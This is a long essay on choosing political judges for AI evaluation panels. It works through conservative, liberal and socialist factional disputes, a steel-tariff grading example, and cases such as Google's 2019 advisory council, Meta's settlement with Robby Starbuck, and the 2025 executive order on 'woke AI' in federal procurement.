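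Each side has its own argument for why it may speak for conservatives. The Freedom Conservatives appeal to continuity. In Law & Liberty's *The Moral Foundations of Freedom Conservatism*, one of their organisers calls their statement "a simple restatement" of what the American movement has believed for many years. In a speech published as RealClearWire's *The State of Freedom Conservatism* (2026), Roy goes back further, to the Declaration of Independence, and mentions that the statement now has more than 350 signatories.

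The National Conservatives appeal to an older inheritance of independent nations and the Bible, but Hazony also has a more practical argument. He told the journalist Elisabeth Zerofsky that post-war conservatism was no longer suited to dealing with open immigration, unrestricted trade and endless wars, the three issues on which Donald Trump won. *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right* (Zerofsky, 2026) also includes comments from Sarah Longwell, who publishes The Bulwark and strongly opposes Trump. Her focus groups with Trump supporters led her to a similar conclusion, that free markets no longer have wide appeal among them.

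These arguments support different kinds of judge. Historians can check claims of continuity against texts, while representatives and surveys can show how popular each side is. The texts don't clearly favour one side. According to National Review, both groups modelled their statements on Young Americans for Freedom's *The Sharon Statement* (1960), a founding document of the modern American movement. It describes the market economy as the only system compatible with personal freedom and constitutional government, which suits the Freedom Conservatives. But Republicans had been the party of high tariffs for decades before the Second World War, so an evaluator who starts the history of conservatism in 1960 gives the Freedom Conservatives an advantage.

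Manifestos exclude people indirectly, by describing a movement in which some of its members would not recognise themselves. John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, who signed the National Conservative statement, complains of this in *FreeCons vs. NatCons* (2023). Drawing on an essay by Roy, he says the purpose of the rival Freedom Conservative statement is to repudiate people like himself. But in a later essay, *National Conservatism, Freedom Conservatism, Americanism*, he finds the text itself so benign that almost any conservative could have signed it.

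A missing signature is weak evidence that someone is outside a movement. In *National Conservatism vs. American Conservatism*, published in the Claremont Review of Books, Charles Kesler of the Claremont Institute explained why he had not signed the 2022 statement. He wanted a more distinctively American conservatism, based on the Constitution and the principles of the Revolution. Several of his Claremont colleagues did sign. Hazony replied in *National Conservatism and Its Discontents* that he remained unconvinced, but each man treated the other as a conservative. An evaluator who chose one signatory of each statement to represent the whole movement would have left out Kesler.

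### One answer about tariffs, read against both statements

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a conservative should think of a 25% tariff on all imported steel. The chatbot replies that a conservative should support it. It argues that a country that can't make steel depends on its rivals to build its warships, and that steel mills hold towns and families together. Canadian steel should face the same tariff as Chinese steel, because the mill is lost whichever country undercuts it. Prices will rise, but independence is worth it, and the government can exempt companies that have shown loyalty to the country.

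Neither statement mentions tariffs, so a judge has to work from the nearest principle.

| Claim in the answer | National Conservatism statement | Freedom Conservatism statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Chinese steel | Accept: the signatories want independence from hostile powers and support for defence industries | Open: they promise free trade only "with free people" |
| Tax Canadian steel equally | Arguable: they want to restore manufacturing, but also favour trade treaties | Reject: Canadians are a free people |
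| Higher prices are worth it | Accept: economic policy must serve the nation's general welfare | Reject: they commit themselves to lowering the cost of living |
| Exempt favoured companies | Reject: they oppose crony capitalism | Reject: they blame cronyism for making basics unaffordable |

A judge who applied the National Conservative statement would probably call the answer faithful, though with a bad last sentence, while one who applied the other statement would call it unfaithful. The two statements conflict most sharply over steel from allies.

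Tariffs on China divide National Conservatives and Freedom Conservatives less. Roy argues on the website of his Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP) that the trade barriers National Conservatives favour would raise the cost of living, but he also wants to be aggressive about unethical trade practices, "especially by China". If the chatbot had proposed a tariff only on Chinese steel, without the exemptions or the remark about prices, a Freedom Conservative might have marked the answer "disputed" rather than unfaithful. If it had instead told conservatives to oppose every tariff, even on warship steel bought from a hostile power, the National Conservative would have objected, and the Freedom Conservative could have defended the answer only on the cost-of-living principle.

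The evaluator should write prompts about particular tariffs. A prompt about "tariffs" in general lets each judge imagine a different policy, which will cause some of the disagreement between them.

The statements are also a poor substitute for living judges. After Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, The American Conservative's *The Midterms Prove Left-Populism Is Rising* listed "going overboard with tariffs" among Trump's mistakes, though the magazine leans nationalist and had published the 2022 statement. Someone who accepts every word about restoring manufacturing can still think a 25% tariff on all steel is too much. In The European Conservative, a critic of the Freedom Conservatives likewise attacks their defence of free trade while agreeing with much of what they believe about free markets. Judges from either camp may well reach the expected verdict for reasons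 the manifestos don't contain, so the rubric should require judges to explain their reasons.

A better answer would have told the user that conservatives disagree about the steel tariff and explained which principle leads to which conclusion. Both judges could then have called the answer faithful while disagreeing about the tariff.

### National Review and the John Birch Society

The best-known exclusion in American conservatism began when Robert Welch called President Dwight Eisenhower a conscious agent of the communist conspiracy in a privately circulated manuscript. Welch, a retired sweet manufacturer, founded the John Birch Society in 1958 to fight communism. William F. Buckley, the founder of the magazine National Review, thought the claim was absurd and discredited serious anti-communists.

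In February 1962 Buckley's National Review published a long editorial that criticized Welch but not the society's members. Many members read the magazine, and Senator Barry Goldwater, whom conservatives hoped to nominate for president, had warned Buckley that respectable people all over Arizona belonged to the society. In October 1965, after Goldwater had lost the election, the magazine condemned the society as a whole.

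Nobody had elected Buckley to do this. His claim rested on the harm Welch was doing to a shared cause and on the standing of Buckley's magazine. The magazine could deny the society a platform, but it could not expel anyone from conservatism. The society survived, and the historian Matthew Dallek argues in *Birchers* (2023) that its way of thinking later returned to the Republican Party.

Buckley's objection to Welch was unusually easy to check because it concerned a factual claim. Welch had said that Eisenhower was a communist agent, and people who disagreed about taxes or the United Nations could agree that this was false. A dispute over tariffs is harder to settle, since both sides may have their facts right and still rank national independence and low prices differently. An evaluator who hears that conservatives have disowned someone should first ask whether the person said something false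 or ranked the principles in an unpopular order.

Gatekeepers can also be wrong about their own tradition. Roy, who admires much of the older movement, points out on FREOPP's website that in 1957 Buckley defended measures by Southern whites to keep power over black citizens, including denying them the vote. Buckley later recanted. Asking National Review in 1962 to name sound conservatives for a panel would have kept Welch off it, but the panel might have marked down an answer saying that conservatism requires equal voting rights.

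### The Heritage Foundation after October 2025

The dispute at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank whose staff are expected to agree in public, was over an existing institution. On 30 October 2025 its president, Kevin Roberts, released a video defending the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, whom other conservatives had attacked for a friendly interview with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. According to Newsmax's *More Than 60 Quit Heritage Over Roberts' Failure to Condemn Antisemitism* (2026), Roberts refused to "cancel" Carlson and called the critics a "venomous coalition". He apologised to staff within days, but the video was still on his account in January.

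Newsmax counted more than 60 senior staff, fellows and trustees who had left Heritage, while Heritage put the number closer to 30 (*Heritage Foundation Continues to See Major Departures*, 2026). Eighteen staff went to Advancing American Freedom, former vice president Mike Pence's think tank. Zerofsky treats these departures as part of a longer series, in which 293 people had left Heritage from 2021 onwards.

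Some of the people leaving objected on doctrinal grounds. Pence said Heritage had "abandoned its principles", citing, among other things, its support for tariffs and its withdrawal of support for Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative think tanks jostle for influence months after Heritage Foundation exodus*. Andrew Hale, a trade analyst who left in January, told Zerofsky he had been the last person there promoting free trade. But Hale also said he could debate policy and would not debate whether the Holocaust had happened. He and others believed a conservative institution had to draw a line at antisemitism. Jewish Insider (2025) published a resignation email whose writer accused Roberts of confusing the cancellation of heretics with proper moral condemnation.

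Roberts claimed to speak for a coalition that could win. He argued that a movement can't govern if it refuses to talk to people who listen to Fuentes's show, and that talking to them meant persuading them, not endorsing him. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Future—and Conservatism’s—Depends on Multiplication, Not Division* also offers a theory of how the think tank can change and stay faithful. It argues that principles are permanent but their application must adapt, so the old alliance of free-marketeers and traditionalists should give way to a "new fusionism" that includes populists.

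This dispute also divides people who were on the same side in the two manifestos, so it is not simply Heritage against Pence. Christopher DeMuth and Hazony both helped draft the National Conservative statement. DeMuth left Heritage, while Hazony joined its board in May 2026 even though he has called Carlson's show a leading source of antisemitism on the right. Reason's *Heritage Foundation Undergoes Mass Staff Exodus as Cracks Open* (2025) makes the same point about two other critics of Carlson's wing, Vivek Ramaswamy, who wants an expensive new federal benefit, and Oren Cass, who rejects "market fundamentalism". An evaluator who seated one judge from Heritage and one from Pence's group could still have nobody who both supports tariffs and opposes Carlson.

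Heritage mostly excluded people by quieter means than expulsion. Before the video, managers had made Richard Reinsch, a free-market conservative, remove his affiliation from an open letter defending individual liberty against authoritarians of the left and right. Afterwards, contributors to Heritage's guide to the constitution pulled out of an event for the book and refused to sign copies. Judges who had spoken at Heritage said they would no longer associate with it. Josh Blackman, the law professor who had been working on the guide, resigned. He recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The New York Times On Heritage Foundation 2.0* (2026) that Heritage fired several of his colleagues and most of the others resigned quietly.

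Heritage's leaders described the same events as discipline. Andy Olivastro, a senior officer, accused some of those who left of "disloyalty", according to NPR's *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving* (2025). Roberts told Zerofsky that certain legal and economic scholars were used to getting their own way, and that it was good they had gone. The commentator Erick Erickson replies in *Mike Pence, (Heritage) Foundation President* that the gatekeeping never stopped, but now lets in apologists for Fuentes and keeps out traditional conservatives.

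Roberts has so far won. Blackman wrote in July 2026 that the new Heritage was firmly established, with new hires who share its president's aims. Roberts was still president in November, when Larson, Schmitz and Robbins (2026) interviewed him about the Republican Party in *President of The Heritage Foundation looks ahead to the future*. Newsroom America's *Heritage Foundation's Kevin Roberts Says Mission Unchanged After Midterm Setback* (2026) reports that he conceded conservatives "took it on the chin" in the midterm elections but said Heritage's mission was unchanged. His fusion is still disputed. Harsanyi (2026), in *Kevin Roberts’s one-sided ‘fusion’ is a NatCon power play*, thinks it gives classical liberals little reason to join.

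An evaluator can infer from a lost post only that an employer and an employee parted. Hale knows as much about conservative arguments for free trade as he did in December. The people listed as "Heritage experts" in 2020 and those listed in 2026 might disagree completely about the steel tariff, so a panel that relies on an institution's name should also give the dates when its judges worked there.

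### Two claims to the word "liberal"

No organisation can expel anyone from liberalism as a whole, so liberals mostly argue about the word "liberal". Classical liberals, who want a limited state and free markets, say they used it first. Avik Roy organised the Freedom Conservative statement, but his think tank describes itself as "a liberal think tank for the 21st century". He explains that Americans came to associate the word with the left after the New Deal of the 1930s. In his view, the older liberalism seeks to conserve America's founding tradition, which makes the two labels compatible, and an evaluator could reasonably consider him for either the liberal or the conservative panel.

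Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, would not have accepted the label "conservative". Hayek (1960), in *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, grants that an American can defend liberty by defending long-established institutions, but he says a liberal values them mainly because they fit his ideals, not because they are old. He even hesitated to call himself a liberal, because so many readers would misunderstand the term, and suggested "Old Whig" instead.

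Egalitarian liberals, who want the state to reduce inequality as well as protect freedom, answer that classical liberals have mistaken a method for the goal. John Dewey argued in *Liberalism and Social Action* (1935) that early liberals fought the state because it was what held people back at the time. In an industrial economy, things other than the state might hold back a worker without savings or schooling, and a liberal who still opposed all public help would be defending an old tactic that now worked against its purpose. Dewey based his claim to the name "liberal" on sharing the early liberals' aim, while Roy bases the same claim on keeping their doctrine.

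The philosopher Samuel Freeman drew the boundary of liberalism differently in *Illiberal Libertarians* (2001). He is an egalitarian, but he counts Hayek and Adam Smith as liberals because they accepted that government has public duties, such as providing some goods that markets don't. He excludes strict libertarians like Robert Nozick. Freeman argues that if all political power came from private contracts, people could sign away their basic liberties and protection would go to whoever paid for it, which resembles feudalism more than liberalism.

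Freeman's exclusion of libertarians depends entirely on whether his argument is good. No libertarian lost a job over it, and most would reply that they take individual liberty more seriously than he does. An evaluator can use his reasoning by asking whether an answer would let people sell their basic liberties.

Classical and egalitarian liberals would also agree on more answers than their rhetoric suggests. Hayek supported a guaranteed minimum income for people who cannot earn one in the market, so a chatbot that calls this a liberal policy should satisfy judges from both camps. If it adds that liberals want the state to narrow the gap between rich and poor, only the classical liberals will object. The meaning of "liberal" also varies by country. Germany's main liberal party favours free markets and lower taxes, so an American evaluator who recruits "liberals" in Berlin may get unexpected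 verdicts.

### The Democratic Socialists of America and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez

The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the largest socialist organisation in the United States, has members, votes and rules. In 2024 its New York City chapter endorsed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress and one of the country's best-known socialists, and asked the national organisation to endorse her too. In June the National Political Committee, which delegates elect at DSA's convention, agreed, with conditions, including that she oppose all American funding for Israel, even for the Iron Dome missile defence system.

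The chapter then withdrew its request, and in July the committee announced that it did not endorse Ocasio-Cortez, though the chapter's own endorsement stood. The committee objected to her vote for a resolution on Israel's right to exist, to a press statement in favour of strengthening Iron Dome, and to a public discussion of antisemitism that she had hosted with pro-Israel figures.

All the parties here had some authorisation. The committee could cite its election by delegates and the policies the convention had adopted. The chapter could cite its members who had knocked on doors for Ocasio-Cortez and would have to work with her afterwards. Ocasio-Cortez had been elected by her district, where most voters don't belong to DSA. None of this gave anyone authority to speak for socialists in general, since many socialists have never joined DSA.

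Withholding an endorsement is a milder step than expulsion. In 2021 some DSA chapters demanded the expulsion of Jamaal Bowman, another member of Congress, after he voted to fund Iron Dome, but the national committee refused. DSA has since become stricter, and its 2025 convention made consistent public opposition to the movement to boycott Israel a possible ground for expulsion.

If the evaluator of the housing answer had considered Ocasio-Cortez as a representative judge, the endorsement dispute would have been a reason to expect objections from some socialists, and a stronger reason not to give her prompts about Israel. It would have had almost no bearing on whether she could judge answers about housing. Two months after the committee's announcement, she and Senator Tina Smith introduced a bill to create social housing with federal money, and the people who had opposed her endorsement would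 have had little basis for calling the idea unsocialist. Organisations often discipline members over one subject, so an evaluator should check which subject it was before dropping a candidate from the whole panel.

### Four ways to divide the seats

An evaluator could include experts from every sizeable faction. Both conservative camps would then judge the tariff answer, and classical and egalitarian liberals would have been on the same panel. But the size of a faction is hard to measure, because most people who call themselves conservative have not signed a manifesto and may not know which camp they are in. The evaluator would have to survey them about issues and infer the factions from their answers. If the evaluator set a threshold, such as 10% of adherents, groups just below it would probably dispute it.

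Following the largest faction is simpler and much cheaper, and it suits an evaluator who wants to predict whether most adherents will accept an answer. But it is a poor way to measure fidelity to the tradition. If 55% of conservatives favoured the steel tariff, a panel drawn only from that majority could mark a sound free-trade answer as unfaithful every time.

An evaluator can find candidates through the movement's institutions, since these people have at least persuaded colleagues to hire or publish them. But institutions come under new leaders, who may favor different people. Republicans sidelined Pat Buchanan in the 1990s over his claims about Jewish control of American foreign policy, and in September 2025 Heritage posted a tribute called "Pat Buchanan Was Right About Everything". Buchanan's fidelity to conservatism had not changed in between. An evaluator who relies on institutions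 therefore needs several with different funders and leaders. The American Enterprise Institute would be a sensible one to include, since the Washington Examiner describes it as having mostly stayed out of the recent infighting.

Reporting each group's scores separately avoids forcing a single verdict. When three National Conservatives and three Freedom Conservatives each mark the tariff answer, readers see that one group called it faithful and the other did not. This requires more judges and will annoy readers who want one number, although the scores can be combined afterwards with simple arithmetic. It is still the best of the four methods for any question on which a tradition is openly divided, because the other methods settle the division before anybody has read an answer.

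### A group that most adherents disown

The followers of Nick Fuentes are a hard case for all four. Many call themselves conservatives or at least part of the right, but most conservatives who have taken a public position on his views reject them.

A size threshold would probably exclude the online activists and young radicals whom Heritage was courting, since a former Heritage analyst told Zerofsky that they are "a tiny, tiny part" of the Republican Party. But people don't object to them for being few, and the threshold would admit them if they grew. Following the largest faction has the same defect and also excludes respectable minorities. Institutions kept such people out in Buckley's time, though imperfectly, but some of the people who left Heritage say that new staff there now repeat Fuentes's arguments. Scoring the group separately only postpones the question, since the evaluator must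 still decide whether to label its scores "conservative".

There are good reasons to refuse such a group a seat on the panel. A judge who thinks Jews cannot be loyal citizens would mark down answers that nearly every other conservative considers basic decency, and a published score would help the group claim the conservative name. Robert George, a legal philosopher who resigned from Heritage's board, argues in posts quoted in Mediaite's *Another Board Member Bails on Heritage Foundation* that both left and right will always have cranks and extremists, and that the important thing is to keep them from becoming mainstream. A seat on a panel would bring them a small step closer to the mainstream. Other judges might also refuse to serve beside such a person, as contributors refused to sign Heritage's book.

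The case against exclusion is that movements have often been wrong about whom to disown. Support for tariffs looked fringe among Republican leaders when Buchanan ran for president in the 1990s. A panel that excluded all his supporters would have missed the view that later prevailed in the party. Rod Dreher, a conservative writer who broke with Carlson over antisemitism, thinks it would be "foolish and even cruel" for leaders simply to ignore the young men who follow Fuentes. An evaluator who excludes them may also never learn what they find persuasive in a model's answers.

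Dreher's point is about politics, and a panel does not have to persuade anyone. The evaluator can study such a group without letting it set the gold labels. If a user asks what Fuentes's followers believe, a reporter or historian who has studied them can serve as a specialist judge and check the answer's accuracy.

The Buchanan objection is more serious, and it calls for a narrow rule. The evaluator should exclude a group only if factions that reject one another all disown it, and each does so because of a principle it has stated for itself. Fuentes's white nationalism meets both conditions. The National Conservatives write that nobody can judge a person's worth by the colour of their skin, and the Freedom Conservatives oppose racial discrimination in all its forms. Pence and Hazony agree on little about trade, yet both have condemned antisemitism on the right. Even Roberts says he doesn't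 endorse what Fuentes says.

The same rule keeps people whom only one side has rejected. Supporters of the steel tariff stay because the National Conservatives accept them. Nozick's followers stay because many classical liberals do not exclude them, although Freeman does. Ocasio-Cortez stays because her own chapter continued to support her. In 1962 the rule would have removed Welch, but probably not an Arizona businessman who had joined his society without believing that Eisenhower was a communist.

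Rival factions could abuse this rule by agreeing to shut out a newcomer who threatens them both. Requiring them to state a principle for the exclusion makes that harder, since dislike alone would not count. The evaluator should also publish the exclusion with its reason and date, and reconsider it when a faction changes its mind.

The rule applies to what a candidate believes, and age, friends and listening habits are poor evidence of that. In leaked footage from a Heritage staff meeting, a young employee said that her generation's unfavourable view of Israel came from Catholic and Orthodox theology, which regards Christian Zionism as a heresy. Some conservatives would call that a cover for antisemitism, and in some cases they may be right. The evaluator can ask each candidate to explain the two statements' principles on race and say whether they accept them. A candidate who accepts the principles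 in both statements should stay on the list even if they want to end aid to Israel.

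## Checking how the recruiting organisation's politics shapes the panel

Someone at the recruiting organisation, which may be a company, a laboratory, an institute or a government agency, has to apply the rule for excluding a group. The politics of the organisation's owner or staff, or of a customer nobody wants to annoy, can tilt a panel even when everyone involved is trying to be fair.

### From a long list to a panel

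Suppose an AI laboratory wants three conservatives to judge answers about immigration, and the employee in charge asks colleagues for names. Most of them studied economics or computer science, so they met the conservatives they know at university or at technology-policy events, and most of those conservatives favour free markets and fairly open borders. Because everyone on the resulting list is a real conservative, the employee may not notice that hardly any of them want much lower immigration. Recording the source of each name exposes the gap. If 15 of 20 names came from colleagues, the laboratory should run a nomination search before going further.

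The employee then removes people whose views seem unreasonable. They may remove a conservative who would halt all immigration for ten years, while whoever is compiling the liberal list keeps a candidate who would close every immigration detention centre. Both positions are controversial, but only the first sounds strange to the laboratory's staff. As a check, the laboratory can list the views that would disqualify a conservative and ask a conservative outsider to write the nearest liberal equivalents. The laboratory should not enforce the first list unless it would also enforce the second.

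A recruiter can also put the political centre in the wrong place. On a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 100 (very conservative), the average voter might be at 50, but an employee might think the average voter is at 40. If the employee wants judges equally far from the centre, they might choose liberals at 20 and conservatives at 60. The liberals are then 30 points from the average voter and the conservatives only 10. Conservatives outside the laboratory will rightly complain that it chose people who are barely conservative. The employee could have avoided this by asking members of the public to place some of the candidates' published statements on the scale, as Sabin-Miller and colleagues did with political statements.

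The list then circulates within the laboratory, where a lawyer may strike out one name, a communications manager another and a senior executive a third. Communications staff understandably want to avoid anyone who has said something that would look bad in a headline, but these are often the people other adherents know and trust. Readers of the published panel list won't know that they were ever candidates. The laboratory should limit how many people have a veto, require written reasons for each veto, and let someone outside the organisation read them.

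Small leanings at each stage of selection compound. Suppose the long list starts with 20 free-market conservatives and 20 nationalist ones, and each of three stages keeps 80% of those remaining in the first group and 60% in the second. The stages are screening for unreasonable views, choosing people near the supposed centre, and internal vetoes. About ten free-market conservatives and four nationalists remain at the end. After the first stage alone, the counts are 16 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance, so the recruiter should count the survivors from each strand at every stage.

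An AI company's owner can bypass all this. In July 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called an answer from its Grok chatbot idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The answer had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead.

Outside pressure can also change a list. On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely progressive in their politics" and will embed their worldview in their models' answers. The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, an opinion article by a former employee of the liberal watchdog Media Matters, treats the speech as the latest use of an old tactic. In 2016 former Facebook workers alleged that the site kept right-leaning stories off its list of trending topics,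 and within days Mark Zuckerberg invited about a dozen prominent conservatives to the company. Facebook later had Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, interview well over a hundred conservatives about their complaints. By the time his report appeared in August 2019, the company had loosened an advertising policy they disliked.

The article also cites two New York University researchers who concluded in 2021 that no reliable evidence supported claims of hostility to conservatives on social media. Several tests have since found that chatbots, which are a different product, lean left. A company may therefore have a good reason to seek conservative advice but still choose its adviser for the wrong reason, such as to placate whoever complained loudest.

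Political pressure doesn't always change a chatbot's politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots on two political quizzes in 2025. The researchers found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved right to suit the new administration. They admit that quizzes are a crude measure, and even Grok was classed as an "establishment liberal" on one of them.

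### Kay Coles James and Google's advisory council

In March 2019 Google set up an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, who were to meet four times that year, but the council lasted nine days. Most of the members were academics. The others were the head of a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, a retired diplomat, and Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation.

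One of the academics, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on 30 March, saying only that he did not think it was the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) counted 855 signatures from employees and 143 from other people by that evening. Nearly 2,500 employees had signed by the time Google ended the council, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google's parent company had about 100,000 staff at the time, so perhaps one in forty signed. Google announced the decision on 4 April, saying the council could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

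The critics thought James would do harm. Their letter cited her tweets, including one against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination on grounds of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). An employee who had helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails for "exactly the populations" that Heritage's policies already aim to harm. For example, some systems had misidentified transgender people. The signatories wanted Google to give vulnerable communities the central places instead.

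They also objected to the defence, made by someone at Google, that the appointment would ensure "diversity of thought". In a passage of the letter that Boing Boing (2019) reprinted, they called this a weaponisation of the language of diversity, because the appointment implied that James's view was valid and worth including in Google's decisions.

James replied in a newspaper article that the Heritage Foundation republished, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019). She argues that companies with so much control over what Americans read need to hear a wide range of opinion. She finds it odd to be called a bigot, as a black woman who at 12 helped integrate an all-white school in Richmond, Virginia. She adds that her fellow members lost the chance to ask her how her policy views fitted with her acceptance of every person. Heritage's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left,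 Betraying Its Own Ideals* defends her more simply, as a conservative voice who would have brought balance to a left-leaning industry.

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics specialist who was also on the council, defended it for a different reason. The members were about to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) argues that losing this scrutiny left everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf the critics had attacked the council.

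Google and James seem to have understood her role differently. People at Google told Bryson that no member was supposed to represent a particular class. The company had looked for people who knew things it didn't, differed widely from one another, and would criticise it forcefully but still listen. Walker's announcement described James as a public policy expert and said that members did not speak for their institutions. But James thought she was contributing her perspective "as a conservative leader". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen her to appease right-wing critics, since its chief executive met President Trump at about the same time, but offered little evidence beyond the timing.

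This confusion made James hard to defend. Google needed to explain what she knew that would help with facial recognition if she was a specialist, or have some sign that conservatives accepted her if she was a representative. Whether they accepted her would have been worth checking. Bryson later added a postscript quoting an encyclopedia account of how conservatives and Trump allies criticised Heritage under James's leadership, increasingly in 2020 and 2021. Kevin Roberts then replaced her.

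The critics' argument about harm applies strongly to a body that influences how a company uses facial recognition, but much less to a panel that scores whether an answer is faithfully conservative, because a judge on that panel has no say in how the system treats transgender people. The argument about endorsement applies to both, but an evaluator can weaken it by stating that a seat on the panel means only that the judge knows, or speaks for, a tradition.

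James held the only openly conservative seat, which made the fight worse because a demand to remove her looked like a demand to remove conservatism. If the panel had included three conservatives of different kinds, the staff could have objected to James on her own record. Google also made the fight worse by publishing the names without explaining how it had found them, and Bryson learned the criteria only by asking.

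Most staff vetoes are less public than this one. If the same employees had seen James's name on a draft list, a few messages to a manager might have been enough to get it removed, and nobody outside Google would have known that the company had considered a conservative.

### Robby Starbuck's role at Meta

In April 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware for $5 million because its chatbot had falsely told users that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 8 August the two sides announced a settlement under which he would advise Meta on reducing political bias and false statements in its AI. Starbuck, a former music video director, was known for online campaigns that pressed companies such as Harley-Davidson and John Deere to drop their diversity programmes.

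Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* gives Starbuck's case for the role. He promised to be "a voice for conservatives" and said he wanted to protect Americans of all political views from biased AI. The chatbot had made other false claims about him, including that he was linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and had allegedly recommended that he lose custody of his children. He had tried to resolve the matter before suing. Meta had already acknowledged the problem he offered to work on, writing that April that all the leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics.

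Critics objected to Robby Starbuck himself and to Meta's motives. PinkNews' *Meta appoints notorious anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck as AI bias advisor* (2025) also describes him as a failed congressional candidate who became a pundit. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* places the appointment among Meta's other moves to the right that year. Meta had made Joel Kaplan, a prominent Republican, its head of policy, put a Trump ally on its board, and ended its partnerships with independent fact-checkers.

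Starbuck got the role because he had a legal claim. His lawsuit gave Meta no evidence that he could measure political bias, knew more than one strand of conservatism, or had the trust of other conservatives, though someone a chatbot has defamed has good reason to care about accuracy and may be unusually alert to errors. His critics' complaints don't show that he was unsuited to the role, since a person can hold offensive opinions and still notice when an answer caricatures conservatives. Meta would have learned more from giving him a trial task with planted errors than from the lawsuit or the criticism.

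The arrangement may also encourage other people to sue. In October 2025 Starbuck brought a similar case against Google. Someone with an equally good complaint who can't afford a lawyer is unlikely to get a seat this way.

Meta declined to tell Duffy whether it was paying Starbuck or whether it had other advisers of this kind, so it is unclear whether a liberal or a socialist did similar work. Starbuck said he would say more "after we complete our work". By December 2026 neither he nor Meta appeared to have published any of his recommendations or any change that resulted from them. Meta's Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but that result doesn't show whether Starbuck's advice had any effect, because Meta released the model four months before the settlement.

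Meta has since shown that an election can change whom a company thinks it should consult. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports that after Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterms, some people inside the company increasingly questioned whether its outreach had leaned too Republican. Soon after the vote, Meta held an event in Washington for a group that included prominent Democrats. A panel recruited this way would change with each Congress, even though the political traditions had hardly changed.

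### What US agencies may ask of a vendor

Federal agencies are large customers for AI, so their purchasing rules give companies a financial reason to care who judges neutrality. President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, about two weeks before the Starbuck settlement. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

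That exception matters for tests of fidelity because it lets a model argue one side when a user asks it to. A model that gives the conservative case on immigration at a user's request, for example, can still comply with the order.

The budget office explained how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

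- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often includes test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can ask about the model's training, standing instructions and content filters, and about changes made to satisfy foreign regulations. It can also ask for the vendor's own tests of political bias and how the vendor ran them, such as with pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies should treat the relevant requirements as material to the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

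The memorandum does not specify who judges neutrality. The buying agency must get enough information to "determine" whether the model complies, but it does not have to use a panel, consult people from different political traditions or record the politics of whoever decides. A vendor can meet the minimum requirements without disclosing who scored its bias test. An agency could sensibly ask for this as part of the test's method.

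Trump's order uses diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma and, as Brookings points out, also lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, all of which are associated with the left. Vought's restatement of the neutrality principle omits the example, and the principle itself doesn't exempt right-wing dogmas. But an official who learned from the order's examples would mostly search for left-wing dogmas, as Mercor's conservative experts were asked to do.

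A coalition of civil society groups tested this by arguing that Grok violated the order. It cited answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Hickok, whose organisation belonged to the coalition, reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. She doesn't say whether any agency formally examined the complaint, so the episode is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a finding that Grok is neutral.

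Hickok mainly objects that vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier budget-office memorandum required independent evaluation of AI that agencies buy, and the new one, M-26-04, doesn't mention it. The earlier requirement may still stand, though, because Vought describes the new memorandum as complementing the old one. Her point about existing contracts is stronger, because agencies need to add the new terms to those only "to the extent practicable", and most of the leading companies already had contracts.

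Pentagon guidance dated 20 October 2026 turned the principles into standard contract language. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice that an output appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Neither report mentions an outside panel to decide whether the output did break them. The budget office's memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

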